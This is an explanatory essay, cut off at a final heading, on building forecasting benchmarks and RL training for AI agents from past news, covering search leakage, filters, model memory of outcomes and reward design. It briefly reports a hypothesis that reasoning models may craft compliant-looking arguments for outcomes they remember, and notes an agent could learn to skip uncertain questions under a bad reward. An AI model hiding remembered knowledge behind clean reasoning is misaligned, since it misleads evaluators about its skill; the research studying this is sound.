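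*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays the first three months of 2026 day by day, using 7.36 million CC-News articles from 141 news sources. The agent starts with 330 open questions and decides which to work on. When it moves to the next day, new articles arrive and it learns the outcomes of any questions that have resolved. The researchers had first tried the search service Brave with a date filter. On a simulated 30 January, Brave returned a page dated 9 January that named the medallists in an Olympic ski race held on 8 February.

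The search tool uses a vector model that finished training in mid-2025, so it can't rank people higher because they became famous in 2026. This works only for replay dates after the model finished training.

The questions have no fixed list of answers. For "Who will be sworn in as Nepal's new prime minister?", the agent names up to five people and gives each a probability. Its score is 1 minus the sum of the squared errors, so an agent that makes no forecast scores 0 and one that is certain of a wrong answer scores −1. An agent that gives a probability of 0.5 to the eventual winner, Balendra Shah, and 0.3 to a rival scores 1 − 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.66. If it gives Shah 0.1 and the rival 0.7, it scores 1 − 0.81 − 0.49 = −0.30.

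GPT-5.5 did best of the five models tested in spring 2026, and its top answer was right on 25% of the questions. The open-weight models, run with their recommended software, scored below 0 and would have done better by making no forecasts. Further experiments with GPT-5.5 show how much its searches contributed:

- When no new articles arrived during the replay, its accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9%.
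- When it researched each question separately, one day before the question resolved, its accuracy rose to 31.2%.
- That was about double its accuracy when it got only the results of a single search for the question's title.

The last comparison is a strong argument for letting an agent search freely instead of giving it a fixed set of results.

Goel and colleagues also found that the answers to some questions were clear before their resolution dates, a problem that no source of past information can solve. One draft question asked which country a regional health body would review alongside the United States at a meeting in April 2026. GPT-5.5 with web search concluded that public evidence had pointed strongly to Mexico since November 2025, so a replay set in March would have tested whether the agent could find old news. The researchers had a model look for the earliest date on which each question's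 answer was clear, moved the resolution date back to that date, and dropped questions that were already settled when the replay period began.

Wang and colleagues built a corpus of 20.1 million English news captures from September 2025 to the end of June 2026, plus 684 Wikipedia articles as they stood before the replay date of 1 July. Its ranking is stricter, with a search engine that matches keywords, counts words only in documents from before the replay date, and always returns the same results for the same query.

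The selection of Wikipedia articles could still give away answers. The researchers picked the articles while writing the questions, based on the people and topics that the questions and their sources mention. If a source reported the outcome, the presence of an article could be a hint. For example, the corpus might include an article about the winner of an award but none about the other candidates. The news captures don't have this problem, because Common Crawl collected them independently of the questions.

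FutureSearch's Bench to the Future (2025) and its successor, BTF-2 (2026), search stored pages in a different way. For BTF-2, FutureSearch collects web pages for each question while the question is open. Its search tool, RetroSearch, then sends the agent's query to today's Google and drops every result that is not in the stored collection, so the old pages appear in Google's current order. Wang and colleagues point out that this allows ranking leakage, which FutureSearch acknowledges, and that the same query can return different results in different runs. The agent also cannot find a stored page that Google no longer returns. Because the pages are collected while the questions are open, FutureSearch has to plan each new set in advance, as with recorded searches.

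### What a news archive misses

News captures leave out most company websites, regulators' notices and specialist pages. Wang and colleagues measured how much this matters by giving eight models the same 287 questions under four conditions. The conditions included the archive, live web search with a language model screening each page, and both together. They report results as a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50.

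| What the agent could search | Average Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0 | 0.221 |
| News and Wikipedia archive | 55.7 | 0.197 |
| Screened live web | 56.5 | 0.189 |
| Both | 56.4 | 0.190 |

With the archive alone, agents got about four-fifths of the improvement they got with both sources. This is encouraging for anyone with a small budget, since the archive's 20 million news pages are a tiny fraction of the web.

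Results varied by subject. On finance and economics, which made up half the questions, the archive did at least as well as the live web. Live search helped more on technology, health and culture. In health, it raised the index by 6.2 points, compared with 2.3 for the archive. Questions in these three subjects often ask whether a company will release a product on time or a regulator will approve a drug, and the best evidence may be on the organisation's own website. Each of the three had only 16 to 27 questions, and health was the only one where the advantage of live search was too large to put down to chance.

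More sources can also mislead. One question was whether India's space agency would launch an uncrewed test flight by 15 September. With the archive, no model put the chance of a launch above 40%. With live search, four models put it between 50% and 75%. Two of them cited a possible launch window circulated on social media and gave it more weight than the programme head's recent statement that the flight would come at the end of the year or later. The agency did not launch the flight by the deadline.

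The comparison also gives a rough idea of how much leaked through the screening. On the questions that every model answered, live search beat the archive by 0.9 points, equivalent to about 0.008 in Brier score. In *ForecastGym*, searching afterwards with a date filter improved scores by 0.030 to 0.144. Wang and colleagues conclude that leaks account for at most this small lead over the archive. That holds only if live search without leaks would have been at least as useful as the archive. If the screening removed good pages and made live search less useful, leaks could account for more than the lead.

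### Live search cleaned by a language model

A trainer who uses a model to clean live search results needs no archive, but depends on how well the model cleans them. The most important design choice is whether to give that model the answer to the forecasting question.

Agentic Time Machine, the filter built by Chai and colleagues, does see it. The researchers tested the filter on 150 search outputs and 150 full pages that they had labelled by hand. It missed 2 of the 26 search outputs it should have blocked and none of the 41 pages it should have blocked. But 14 of the 55 pages it blocked were safe.

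One of the misses involved a question about the top film at the American box office. A search result was dated 2019, but its snippet listed the leading films for a weekend in March 2026, with the answer first. In one of the wrongly blocked cases, the question was whether *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Best Picture Oscar. The filter removed *Variety*'s predictions, published two days before the announcement, because they included the film.

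Chai and colleagues argue that such mistakes only require some extra searching, since the agent can find the same evidence elsewhere, while a single leak ruins the test. That is reasonable for one question, but over many questions a filter with access to the answers can distort the evidence in a consistent direction.

Suppose eight of ten critics expect a film to get a nomination and two don't. If the film is nominated, the filter might remove half of the eight correct predictions, so the agent sees four critics expecting a nomination and two not. If it isn't nominated, the filter might remove one of the two correct predictions, so the agent sees eight critics expecting a nomination and one not. An agent trained on such replays could learn that a near-unanimous consensus is a sign of error, which would be badly wrong on live questions, where nobody filters the evidence.

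*OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan et al., 2026) avoids this problem by showing the filter only the search result and the last permitted date. In a check of 10,000 results that the filter kept, a language model flagged 137 as containing facts from after that date. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 other results. The measured leak rate is 1.37%, and the true rate is unlikely to be above about 1.7%.

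An agent in this benchmark can see up to 20 results per question, of which the filter keeps about eight. If leaks occurred at random, about 10% of forecasts would involve at least one leak. Many of these leaks may be harmless, because the audit counted any later fact, even if it didn't help answer the question.

To reach this low rate, the filter discarded 57% to 60% of the results that had already passed a date filter, while the reviewer that Wang and colleagues used withheld only 16% of pages. The two teams collected different pages, but their instructions probably explain much of the difference. Ma and colleagues tell their filter to drop any mention of a scheduled event or speculation about the time after the cutoff. For the Bank of England question, that would remove a preview saying when the committee would meet and how economists expected it to vote. Wang and colleagues keep such pages,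 and their reviewer ignores sidebars when it judges an article.

Ma and colleagues also tested four models on 300 questions under three conditions. On their 100-point scale, the models averaged about 43 without search, 58 with the full filter and 73 with only a date filter. The full filter removed nearly half of the gain from date-filtered search. Some of that gain must have come from leakage, but the filter also removed legitimate previews and schedules, so the experiment can't separate the effect of leakage from that of legitimate information.

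Chai and colleagues offer evidence that scores from a cleaned web carry over to live questions. Across 11 runs, scores under their filter had a correlation of 0.92 with scores in FutureX, a live forecasting contest. But the runs came from only five forecasting methods, each with a single live score from one week, so the sample is smaller than it looks. The test also compared overall scores, not individual questions as Epochal's did. It suggests that the filter can help a developer choose between methods, but doesn't show that a replay reproduces a particular forecast.

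Each new page costs money to clean. Wang and colleagues spent about $1,200 on reviews across all their runs. They save each decision, so a page needs only one review for a given replay date, however many agents open it. Saved decisions would help less in a training run with thousands of replay dates, because a page that is safe for a replay date in June may contain leaks for one in May.

Live search also returns different results from month to month. Ma and colleagues handled this in their three-way comparison by saving the search results and searching only that saved collection. Filtering can't restore the earlier text of an updated page, so cleaned live search works best for replay dates in the last few months.

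### Archives of the broad web

An archive such as Time Portal combines several of these advantages. The agent chooses its own searches, which can reach company and government pages as well as news, and the trainer doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve. The archive also keeps the original text of pages that have since changed, and the trainer doesn't have to rely on a model to detect pages that contain later information.

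Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this breadth will make only a modest difference for recent questions on finance and economics. It should matter more for subjects with little news coverage and for replay dates that a trainer's news collection doesn't cover. FutureSim's corpus, for example, starts in 2023, and Common Crawl announced CC-News only in 2016.

In exchange, the trainer has to trust the vendor's document dates and search rankings. With a frozen corpus, the trainer can inspect every document, see exactly how the search engine ranks results, and search without depending on the vendor's servers.

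Time Portal competes with Exa Snapshot and with two services called Time Machine, one from Perplexity and one from Keenable. Exa Snapshot is the best tested, because of the audits in OWE-Bench. Vendors' figures are a reason to try a service, but a trainer should run the same tests on each before choosing.

### Matching the source to the project

| Source | Leakage | Coverage | Cost | Same results in a second run? | Delay |
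|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded searches | Almost none | Results of the recorded queries only | About $130 for 150 questions | Yes | Recording must start before the outcome |
| Frozen news corpus | Almost none, if the ranking uses only old data | News, with few company or official pages | Free pages, plus storage and a search engine | Yes | None for dates the crawl covers |
| Cleaned live search | 1.4% of retained results in one audit | Today's web, minus removed and vanished pages | About $1,200 for one benchmark's reviews | Only if the trainer saves the results | None |
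| Broad archive | Late or undatable content in 0.3% to 1% of Exa Snapshot sessions | Widest, but uneven | Depends on the vendor | Usually, until the archive grows | None |

A researcher who wants to compare models, or different ways of keeping notes, should use recorded searches, because every model gets the same evidence. A frozen news corpus is the best starting point for a university group or small company that wants to train an agent to search. It is cheap and repeatable, and the group can publish a list of its documents so that others can rebuild the corpus. Cleaned live search suits a quick test on recent questions about technology or health, provided that the filter isn't given the answers.

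A broad archive makes the most sense for a company that will train an agent on many thousands of questions from many dates and subjects. It can spread the licence fee over a large project and afford to check the vendor's claims. It may still want a frozen corpus for comparison. If the agent does much better with the archive on questions that the news covered well, the company should look for leaks before it attributes the gain to the extra pages.

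Whatever source they use for training, developers should also record searches for some questions that are open now. These recordings can't be made later, and for a few hundred dollars they provide a test set whose evidence certainly predates the outcomes.

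## What the model already remembers

Giving a language model only past information can't remove what it learned in training. Training data that runs to 2026 includes a vast number of documents mentioning Donald Trump's victory in the 2016 US presidential election, so a model trained on it may be able to name the winner even if the archive returns only pages captured before election day.

When Time Portal launched, 雷峰网 objected that a question about the 2008 financial crisis would test a model's memory instead of its reasoning, and wrote that Time Portal has not fully solved this problem. The journalist's explanation, which doesn't quote Epochal, is that the company can't erase the model's memory, so it began by blocking outside information. Epochal's test on 347 questions doesn't answer the objection, because the outcomes were only weeks old.

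Economists who test language models on past data have the same difficulty. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) shows that models can recall exact economic figures from before their knowledge cutoffs. The researchers argue that nobody can separate skill from memory for those years, since any forecast is consistent with both. If a model gives Trump a 60% chance of winning, the estimate may come from good analysis of the polls or may be skewed by memory of the result.

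### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

The simplest remedy is an instruction such as "use only knowledge available before 1 January 2023". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, using nine models and 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. Of these, 201 had resolved before the models' earliest knowledge cutoff, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 were meant to have resolved after the latest cutoff. The models answered with and without the instruction, and with and without a request to reason step by step. If the instruction worked, models given it would do about as well on the old questions as on the new ones.

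The models did much better on the old questions, with an average Brier score of 0.11, apparently without the instruction. On the new questions they averaged 0.24, barely better than answering 50% every time. The instruction closed 48% of the gap, leaving about 0.07. That is slightly more than the 0.055 gain estimated earlier for a search with a leaky date filter, though the questions and models differ.

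| Models | Remaining gap, direct answer | Remaining gap, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Six classed as non-reasoning | 0.064 | 0.067 |
| Three classed as reasoning | 0.086 | 0.097 |

Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, forecast the new questions well but had the larger gaps. Li and colleagues suggest this training rewards both correct answers and reasoning that appears to follow instructions, so a model that remembers an outcome could learn to build an acceptable argument for it. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, and three models is a small sample. The grouping is also doubtful, because OpenAI released two of the "non-reasoning" models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, as reasoning models.

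Two checks make it unlikely that the new questions were hard enough to explain much of the gap. Forecasters on Metaculus did almost as well on the new questions (0.243) as on the old ones (0.232). The other check used questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek, which could remember the outcomes, scored 0.136 on these, and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 did slightly better than DeepSeek, with 0.21 against 0.23.

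The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions, leaving a gap of 0.010, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, leaving 0.111. Li and colleagues think knowledge of heavily reported events, such as elections, is harder for a model to suppress.

This experiment tested models on prompts alone, not agents searching an archive. Good pages from the time would improve the forecasts an agent can make without memory of the outcome, so memory might add less. But those pages might also trigger the model's memory by naming the people and places involved.

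### Why clean reasoning can hide a remembered answer

An instruction changes the text a model responds to, but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training. In the weights, what the model learned about the result of the 2016 election is mixed with what it learned about the candidates and the states, so there is no separate record of the election for it to ignore. Knowledge of the result can make the model more likely to produce some arguments than others.

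On the morning of that election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance. Suppose a model told to forget the result writes about Hillary Clinton's weak support among Midwestern workers and the polls that had misjudged the Brexit vote that June, then gives Trump 55%. Every fact was public at the time, so a reader checking for later information would find none. The model's Brier score is 0.20, compared with 0.50 for FiveThirtyEight's forecast, and the improvement may come entirely from knowing which facts to stress.

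Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the models' written reasoning for references to anything after the date in the instruction. It found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models' answers. People who checked a sample of 36 agreed with GPT-4o 94% of the time. The reasoning models had the larger gap, even though GPT-4o found such references in slightly fewer of their answers.

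One question was whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10% to 20% as a starting point, and answered 4%. A careful forecaster could have given the same number, so this answer alone doesn't show that the model remembered the outcome. The advantage of remembering shows up only across many questions. Other answers were plainly contaminated. Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted with certainty that a country would join NATO in 2023, and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments in March of that year.

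In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that such instructions work fairly well when a question asks directly for a later fact, but poorly when the fact affects the answer only indirectly. Most forecasts are of the second kind. Hiding names doesn't solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that models can often identify a disguised company from a few clues.

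Software can catch the plainly contaminated answers. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a system that uses an outside search to date the claims in a model's reasoning and compares those dates with the cutoff, since models can't reliably date their own knowledge. On 350 cases involving Supreme Court rulings, basketball salaries and share rankings, the system reduced leakage by 75% to 99%. But it measures leakage one claim at a time, so it would probably catch the Turkish ratification and pass the argument about the Midwest, where every claim has an acceptable date.

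### Using only events after the cutoff

Li and colleagues recommend testing only on questions that resolve after the knowledge cutoff of every model involved, which rules out nearly all of Time Portal's archive. If a model's data ends in June 2026 and the archive runs to November, only five of the archive's roughly 360 months, or 1.4%, remain.

The replay date should also fall after the cutoff. If a trainer takes a question that resolved in September 2026 and replays it as of April, the model's training data won't include the outcome but may include events from May and June. A three-month question therefore has to open in the first two of the five months after the cutoff, and a six-month question doesn't fit.

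The share of usable questions is probably higher than 1.4%, because prediction markets list far more questions now than they did in 2006. But questions from one short period have much in common. Five months may pass without a recession or a change of government in most countries, so questions from that period are a poor test of how an agent would handle either.

A trainer can get more months by choosing an older model. Li and colleagues list June 2024 as the cutoff for gpt-oss-120b, which leaves 29 months, or about 8% of the archive. That is almost six times as much material, but the model is weaker. A trainer comparing several models can use only the months after the latest cutoff among them.

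### Why a stated cutoff can be wrong

These calculations depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, which developers don't always state precisely. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a benchmark for finding where a model's knowledge ends, reports that models often have several partial cutoffs from different phases of training. For example, a developer might pretrain a model on web pages up to June, then refine it on examples written in September. If the developer states only the June date, a trainer could replay an August question whose answer the model has already seen.

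A model's knowledge can also end earlier than its stated cutoff suggests. *LLMLagBench* describes research that traces such mismatches to old material in new Common Crawl collections and to failures to remove duplicates. Relying on a stated cutoff that is too late excludes months that could have been used for testing, but it doesn't invalidate the test.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. It also counts as new a question about whether Israel and Lebanon would have a ceasefire by 1 January 2025, although the ceasefire began in November 2024, before Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated cutoff of January 2025. Misclassifying questions in this way would make the measured gap too small, so the true effect of memory may be somewhat larger.

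A trainer with access to a model's word probabilities can check the cutoff by measuring perplexity, or how poorly the model predicts a text. *DatedGPT* (2026), which presents a family of models with different yearly cutoffs, tested one whose data ended in 2020. Its perplexity began to rise on text from around that date and kept rising on later text.

Most commercial models don't give customers enough access for this. The trainer can instead ask the model for facts with known dates and look for the date when correct answers stop. CutoffBench, a public benchmark, automates this with sports and financial data. Leaving a margin after that date is sensible, but a two-month margin would reduce the five usable months to three.

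### Models trained only on older text

A point-in-time language model, also called a chronologically consistent model, is trained only on text published before a chosen date, so it has no knowledge of later events to suppress. One such model can serve many replay dates. If its data ends in 2013, an agent built on it can replay any date from 2014 onwards and look up events since 2013 in the archive.

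*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents ChronoGPT-Instruct. Its earliest version was pretrained and instruction-tuned on text up to 1999, so it can be tested on more than two decades of later events. The table gives the number of months after each model's cutoff, with yearly cutoffs assumed to fall at the end of December.

| Model | Training data ends | Later months in the archive | Approximate share |
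|---|---|---|---|
| A new model, as in the example above | June 2026 | 5 | 1.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | June 2024 | 29 | 8% |
| *DatedGPT*, 2020 version | 2020 | 71 | 20% |
| ChronoGPT-Instruct, 1999 version | 1999 | 323 | 90% |

Models trained this way are much less capable than ordinary ones. ChronoGPT-Instruct's developers compare it with models of roughly two or three billion parameters, and offer it as a way to measure the effect of later knowledge, not as a strong model. Malamud, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, narrowed the gap by training models of up to 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (pieces of words) of dated web text. They report common-sense reasoning and language comprehension approaching those of Google's Gemma-3-4B (2025) and Meta's LLaMA-7B (2023).

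That is impressive for a model with no knowledge of later events, but the models that now run forecasting agents are far more capable. An agent has to plan searches, judge conflicting reports and write working programs, and a model of this size would probably do all three badly. Making the model larger may not help much for the earliest dates, because there is less text to learn from. Text from before 2000 also contains no examples of an AI agent using a search tool, and anyone who writes such examples today must keep later knowledge out of them.

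Even weak models can be used to measure how much memory inflates a result. *DatedGPT* builds share portfolios from models' predictions in two ways. The first uses, for each year, a version of the model whose training data ended the year before. The second uses the 2024 version for every year, so its training data may include what happened. Using the 2024 version raised the average return of one *DatedGPT* model from 28.3 to 33.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or by 17%. The increase was 10% for PIT-4B, another dated model, and 64% for a variant of PIT-4B with much lower returns. A trainer therefore can't measure the effect once and subtract the same percentage from every agent's score.

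Dated models could also help with ranking leakage in vector search. *NoLBERT* (2025) describes a model trained only on text from 1976 to 1995, which represents words with the meanings they had in that period. Meanings change over time. For example, "running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. Such a model might suit searches of the late-1990s web, though this is an inference, and the model may need further training to search well.

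Time Portal's archive could supply the text for better dated models, provided that its capture times are right, though this too is an inference.

### Measuring what the model remembers

To use a strong current model on older questions, a trainer can first give it the questions without search, then drop any it can answer from memory. Epochal's test included a similar run without web access.

The obvious way to filter out remembered results, dropping every question that the model answers correctly with high confidence, causes a new bias. Suppose a trainer has 100 old elections in which the favourite had a 90% chance, and the favourite won 90 of them. A model that remembers none of the results would still give each favourite about 90% from general knowledge. If the trainer drops every question that the model answers correctly with at least 90% confidence, only the ten upsets remain. An agent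 trained on that set would learn that favourites always lose.

A better test is to ask for details that the model can't work out by reasoning, such as the winner's exact share of the vote, and drop the election if it answers correctly. This can still bias the question set, because the model is probably more likely to recall a famous upset than a routine win. The trainer should check whether favourites in the remaining questions won about as often as market prices at the time implied.

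Lopez-Lira and colleagues warn that tests of a model's memory give only a lower bound on what it remembers. A model that can't recall a vote share may still lean towards the candidate who won. In an earlier version of their paper, they found that exact recall seemed randomly scattered across dates and types of data. A model's failure to recall March's unemployment rate is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't know April's.

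With thousands of forecasts, a trainer can look for memory statistically. *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* starts from an estimate of how likely it is that each text was in the model's training data. It then fits

outcome = *β*₁ × forecast + *β*₂ × familiarity + *β*₃ × (familiarity × forecast) + error,

where familiarity is that estimate. If *β*₃ is positive, forecasts track outcomes more closely on texts the model has probably seen, which is a sign of memory. One application has Llama 3.3 70B predict share returns from 91,357 headlines published between 2012 and 2023. Another 7,568 headlines, from 2024, fall after the model's knowledge cutoff and serve as a control.

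The method needs adapting for replays. A question written today about 2015 wasn't in the training data, but news of its outcome probably was, so the trainer would have to estimate how familiar the model is with those reports instead. The test also can't show that an individual question is uncontaminated, because it detects a pattern across the whole set.

### What the older decades are still good for

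The years before the cutoff probably have several uses, though this is an inference that none of the studies above tested. Trainers can use those years to check the archive for late pages, wrong versions and ranking leakage, since these checks work even if the model's training data included the outcomes. They can also safely use old questions to check whether an agent's programs run and whether it can find a page that the trainer knows is in the archive.

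Some old questions may still work as forecasting exercises if the model remembers little about them. Li and colleagues found a small gap for business questions, which suggests starting with questions such as whether a mid-sized company met its sales target, and avoiding elections and wars. The trainer would still have to test for memory and treat the scores as upper limits on the agent's skill.

A trainer could also score an agent's forecasts of past events against the market price at the time instead of the outcome. If the price implied a 20% chance and the agent's memory of the result pushed its forecast up to 55%, its score would get worse. The trainer would have to hide the price, or the agent could copy it. This would teach the agent to estimate what informed people believed, but not to forecast better than they did.

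The older pages may be most useful for forecasting the real future. Suppose an agent has to estimate whether a company will open a factory on its announced date. It could collect a few hundred similar announcements from 2005 to 2020, as companies first published them, and count how many openings were late. A search of today's web would miss many of the original dates, because companies revise their pages. The model's memory does no harm here, because the outcome it is forecasting hasn't happened yet.

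## Training a forecaster on past events

Epochal's phrase "time as the universal verifier" means that known outcomes can supply the rewards for reinforcement learning. 量子位 explains that a computer can check forecasts against these outcomes, as it checks code against test cases. It can score thousands of forecasts this way without a person reading any of them.

These grades are noisier than test results, because a well-judged probability can still receive a poor reward on any single question. "Universal" is also too broad a term, because this grading works only for precisely worded questions whose answers are published where a computer can find them.

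### One round of training

Take the earlier question of whether at least three members of the Bank of England's committee would vote to leave interest rates unchanged in August 2025. One round of training on it has six steps:

1. The trainer's software draws the question from a collection of resolved ones.
2. It sets the replay date, for example to noon on 7 August 2025.
3. The agent searches, reads pages, perhaps runs a calculation, and states a probability.
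4. The agent starts again from scratch several times. Its searches, reasoning and forecasts differ between attempts.
5. The software looks up the outcome and scores every forecast.
6. It adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

The adjustment covers the agent's search queries as well as its reasoning and forecast. It should leave out the text of the pages, because the model didn't write it. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves that text out, so its agents learn what to search for without learning to reproduce search results.

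The trainer also needs a penalty for giving no answer. Afifi and colleagues reward a forecast with one minus its squared error, and give 0.55 to an attempt that ends without a forecast. An agent that honestly reports a well-founded probability can expect at least 0.75, which is what it gets for answering 50% when it has no idea, so answering always has the higher expected reward. If the reward for not answering were 0.8, the agent would learn to skip the most uncertain questions.

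### Comparing forecasts of the same event

The three reinforcement-learning experiments described below all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt's reward with its group's average. Suppose four attempts at the Bank of England question give probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the reward is the negative squared error. Four members voted for no change, so the event happened, and the rewards are −0.64, −0.25, −0.16 and −0.01. Subtracting their mean, −0.265, from each reward gives the attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt.

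| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it does not | Average when the true chance is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.375 | +0.325 | −0.095 |
| 0.5 | +0.015 | +0.115 | +0.055 |
| 0.6 | +0.105 | +0.005 | +0.065 |
| 0.9 | +0.255 | −0.445 | −0.025 |

Subtracting the mean adjusts for the question's difficulty. After an upset, every attempt may score badly, but the best of them still gets a positive advantage.

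A single outcome pushes the model towards overconfidence. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.9 gets the most encouragement, and a forecast of 1.0 would have got even more. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of 0.2 gets the most. The forecast of 0.6 never gets the most from a single outcome, even if 0.6 was the true chance. But over many questions with a true chance of 0.6, the two pushes combine as in the last column, and the forecast of 0.6 gets the most encouragement overall.

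The number of questions needed depends on the size of the error. The advantage of the 0.9 forecast varies between +0.255 and −0.445 but averages only −0.025, so it takes about 750 independent questions for that average to reach twice its standard error. For the 0.2 forecast, about 50 are enough. Training can therefore correct bad misjudgements with far fewer questions than it needs to correct moderate overconfidence.

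An essay on the forum LessWrong, *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, calls this noise a solved problem because language models already learn to predict the next word from text that contains typing errors. Developers make large adjustments to the model at first and gradually make them smaller, so that the errors average out. The analogy is sound, but pretraining averages over trillions of words, while the experiments below each had only one to three thousand outcomes.

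### Why related questions count for less

Questions about the same event often share its luck. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from an AI company, uses a dataset in which 820 events produce 4,767 questions, or about 5.8 per event. If *n* questions come in groups of *m*, and the errors within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth about

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

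independent questions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the 4,767 questions are worth about 1,400. With a correlation of 1, they are worth only 820.

Related questions can also spoil a test. If a model is trained on whether a candidate won an election and then tested on the size of the victory, the training data already contains part of the answer. Thinking Machines therefore divides the data by event and by date. Training events closed before 20 October 2025, validation events began after it, and the recipe drops 49 events that were open both before and after that date.

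### A standard step that distorts probabilities

Ordinary GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.233 if the event happens and 0.281 if it doesn't, so the division enlarges the advantages more when the event happens. This changes the average advantage of the 0.9 forecast from −0.025 to +0.025, so training would encourage that forecast even though it is 0.3 too high.

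Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive where this leads when groups are large. For a yes-or-no question with a true chance of *q*, training pulls the forecasts towards

(*q*/*σ*₁) / (*q*/*σ*₁ + (1 − *q*)/*σ*₀)

instead of *q*, where *σ*₁ and *σ*₀ are the standard deviations of the rewards if the event happens and if it doesn't. Suppose *q* is 0.7 and the model's forecasts all lie close to 0.7. Small differences between forecasts then change the reward 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.3 times as much when the event fails to happen, so *σ*₀ is 2.3 times *σ*₁ and the formula gives 0.84. Once the forecasts have moved up to 0.84, it gives more than 0.92. The target keeps moving ahead of the forecasts, towards certainty.

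The researchers confirmed the problem by training the same model with and without the division. The division made the model's probabilities worse but hardly changed its accuracy, meaning how often it gave the correct option the highest probability, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Their method, AlphaBet, leaves the division out, as Chandak and colleagues had done earlier.

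### What the experiments achieved

AlphaBet takes its questions from *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which combines 1,568 resolved Polymarket events with a frozen corpus of 18.8 million news articles from CC-News. An agent can search the articles, read them and run Python code. The training events opened and closed between June 2025 and February 2026, and the 230 test events between March and May 2026.

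Each event gets between three and ten replay dates, roughly the square root of its number of usable days. An event with 36 usable days, for example, gets six. This keeps long-running events from dominating the training.

Most of the test events have more than two possible outcomes, so the researchers add up the squared errors for all of an event's outcomes. This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and for a yes-or-no question it is twice the usual score. On the test events, an agent that gives every outcome the same probability scores 0.771, and Polymarket's prices score 0.498. None of the 12 models the researchers tested matched Polymarket's prices. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.546.

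Forecast-Dojo's own training experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. The researchers recorded a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters as it worked through 1,028 of the training events, then trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to reproduce its searches, reasoning and forecasts. The smaller model's score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (lower is better). Despite this large gain, it finished only 0.022 better than equal guessing because it had started far worse.

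AlphaBet used the same 1,028 events to train GLM-4.5-Air with reinforcement learning. This open-weight model was released in July 2025, before any of those events, so its original training data couldn't include their outcomes. The agent forecast each event as of several dates, making 3,965 event-date pairs in all, and each forecast received its own reward. The researchers then tested the agent on the 230 later events and on 343 questions from FutureX, replayed with the same kind of news corpus.

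| Forecaster | Forecast-Dojo: accuracy | Brier score (0 to 2) | FutureX: accuracy | Brier score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal guessing | 22.9% | 0.771 | 30.6% | 0.680 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| The same with BLF | 45.8% | 0.671 | 51.1% | 0.592 |
| The same with OpenForecaster training | 42.8% | 0.765 | 52.6% | 0.583 |
| AlphaBet, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
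| AlphaBet, several dates and a notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |
| AlphaBet, several dates, no notebook | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 | 58.9% | 0.497 |

On Forecast-Dojo's test events, AlphaBet's best version closed 45% of the gap between the untrained model and the market, and did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.6. But BLF, a method in which an untrained model keeps revising a written estimate as it searches, achieved more than half of that improvement, so a developer has reason to try a better procedure before paying for training.

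OpenForecaster, a method by Chandak and colleagues, trains a model on articles that software has picked in advance. This training made the model worse on Forecast-Dojo but better on FutureX. At test time, the trained model used its tools 8.3 times per forecast, down from 12.4 before training. Ye and colleagues think the model judged the evidence better but collected too little of it.

Training on several dates per event, rather than one, helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Brier score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before an event was settled, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Both versions had the same amount of training and the same 1,028 outcomes. The extra dates show the model the same question with different amounts of evidence, though they can't reduce the luck in those outcomes.

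The belief notebook is a summary of the agent's current view, evidence and open questions, which the agent writes at one date and reads at the next. The version with a notebook did slightly worse on every measure. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because each forecast earns only its own reward, so nothing rewards the agent for writing notes that help it later. In the tests on Forecast-Dojo, notebooks improved the scores of six models and worsened those of six others. They also cut the cost per forecast by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models.

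### Better searching or better judgement

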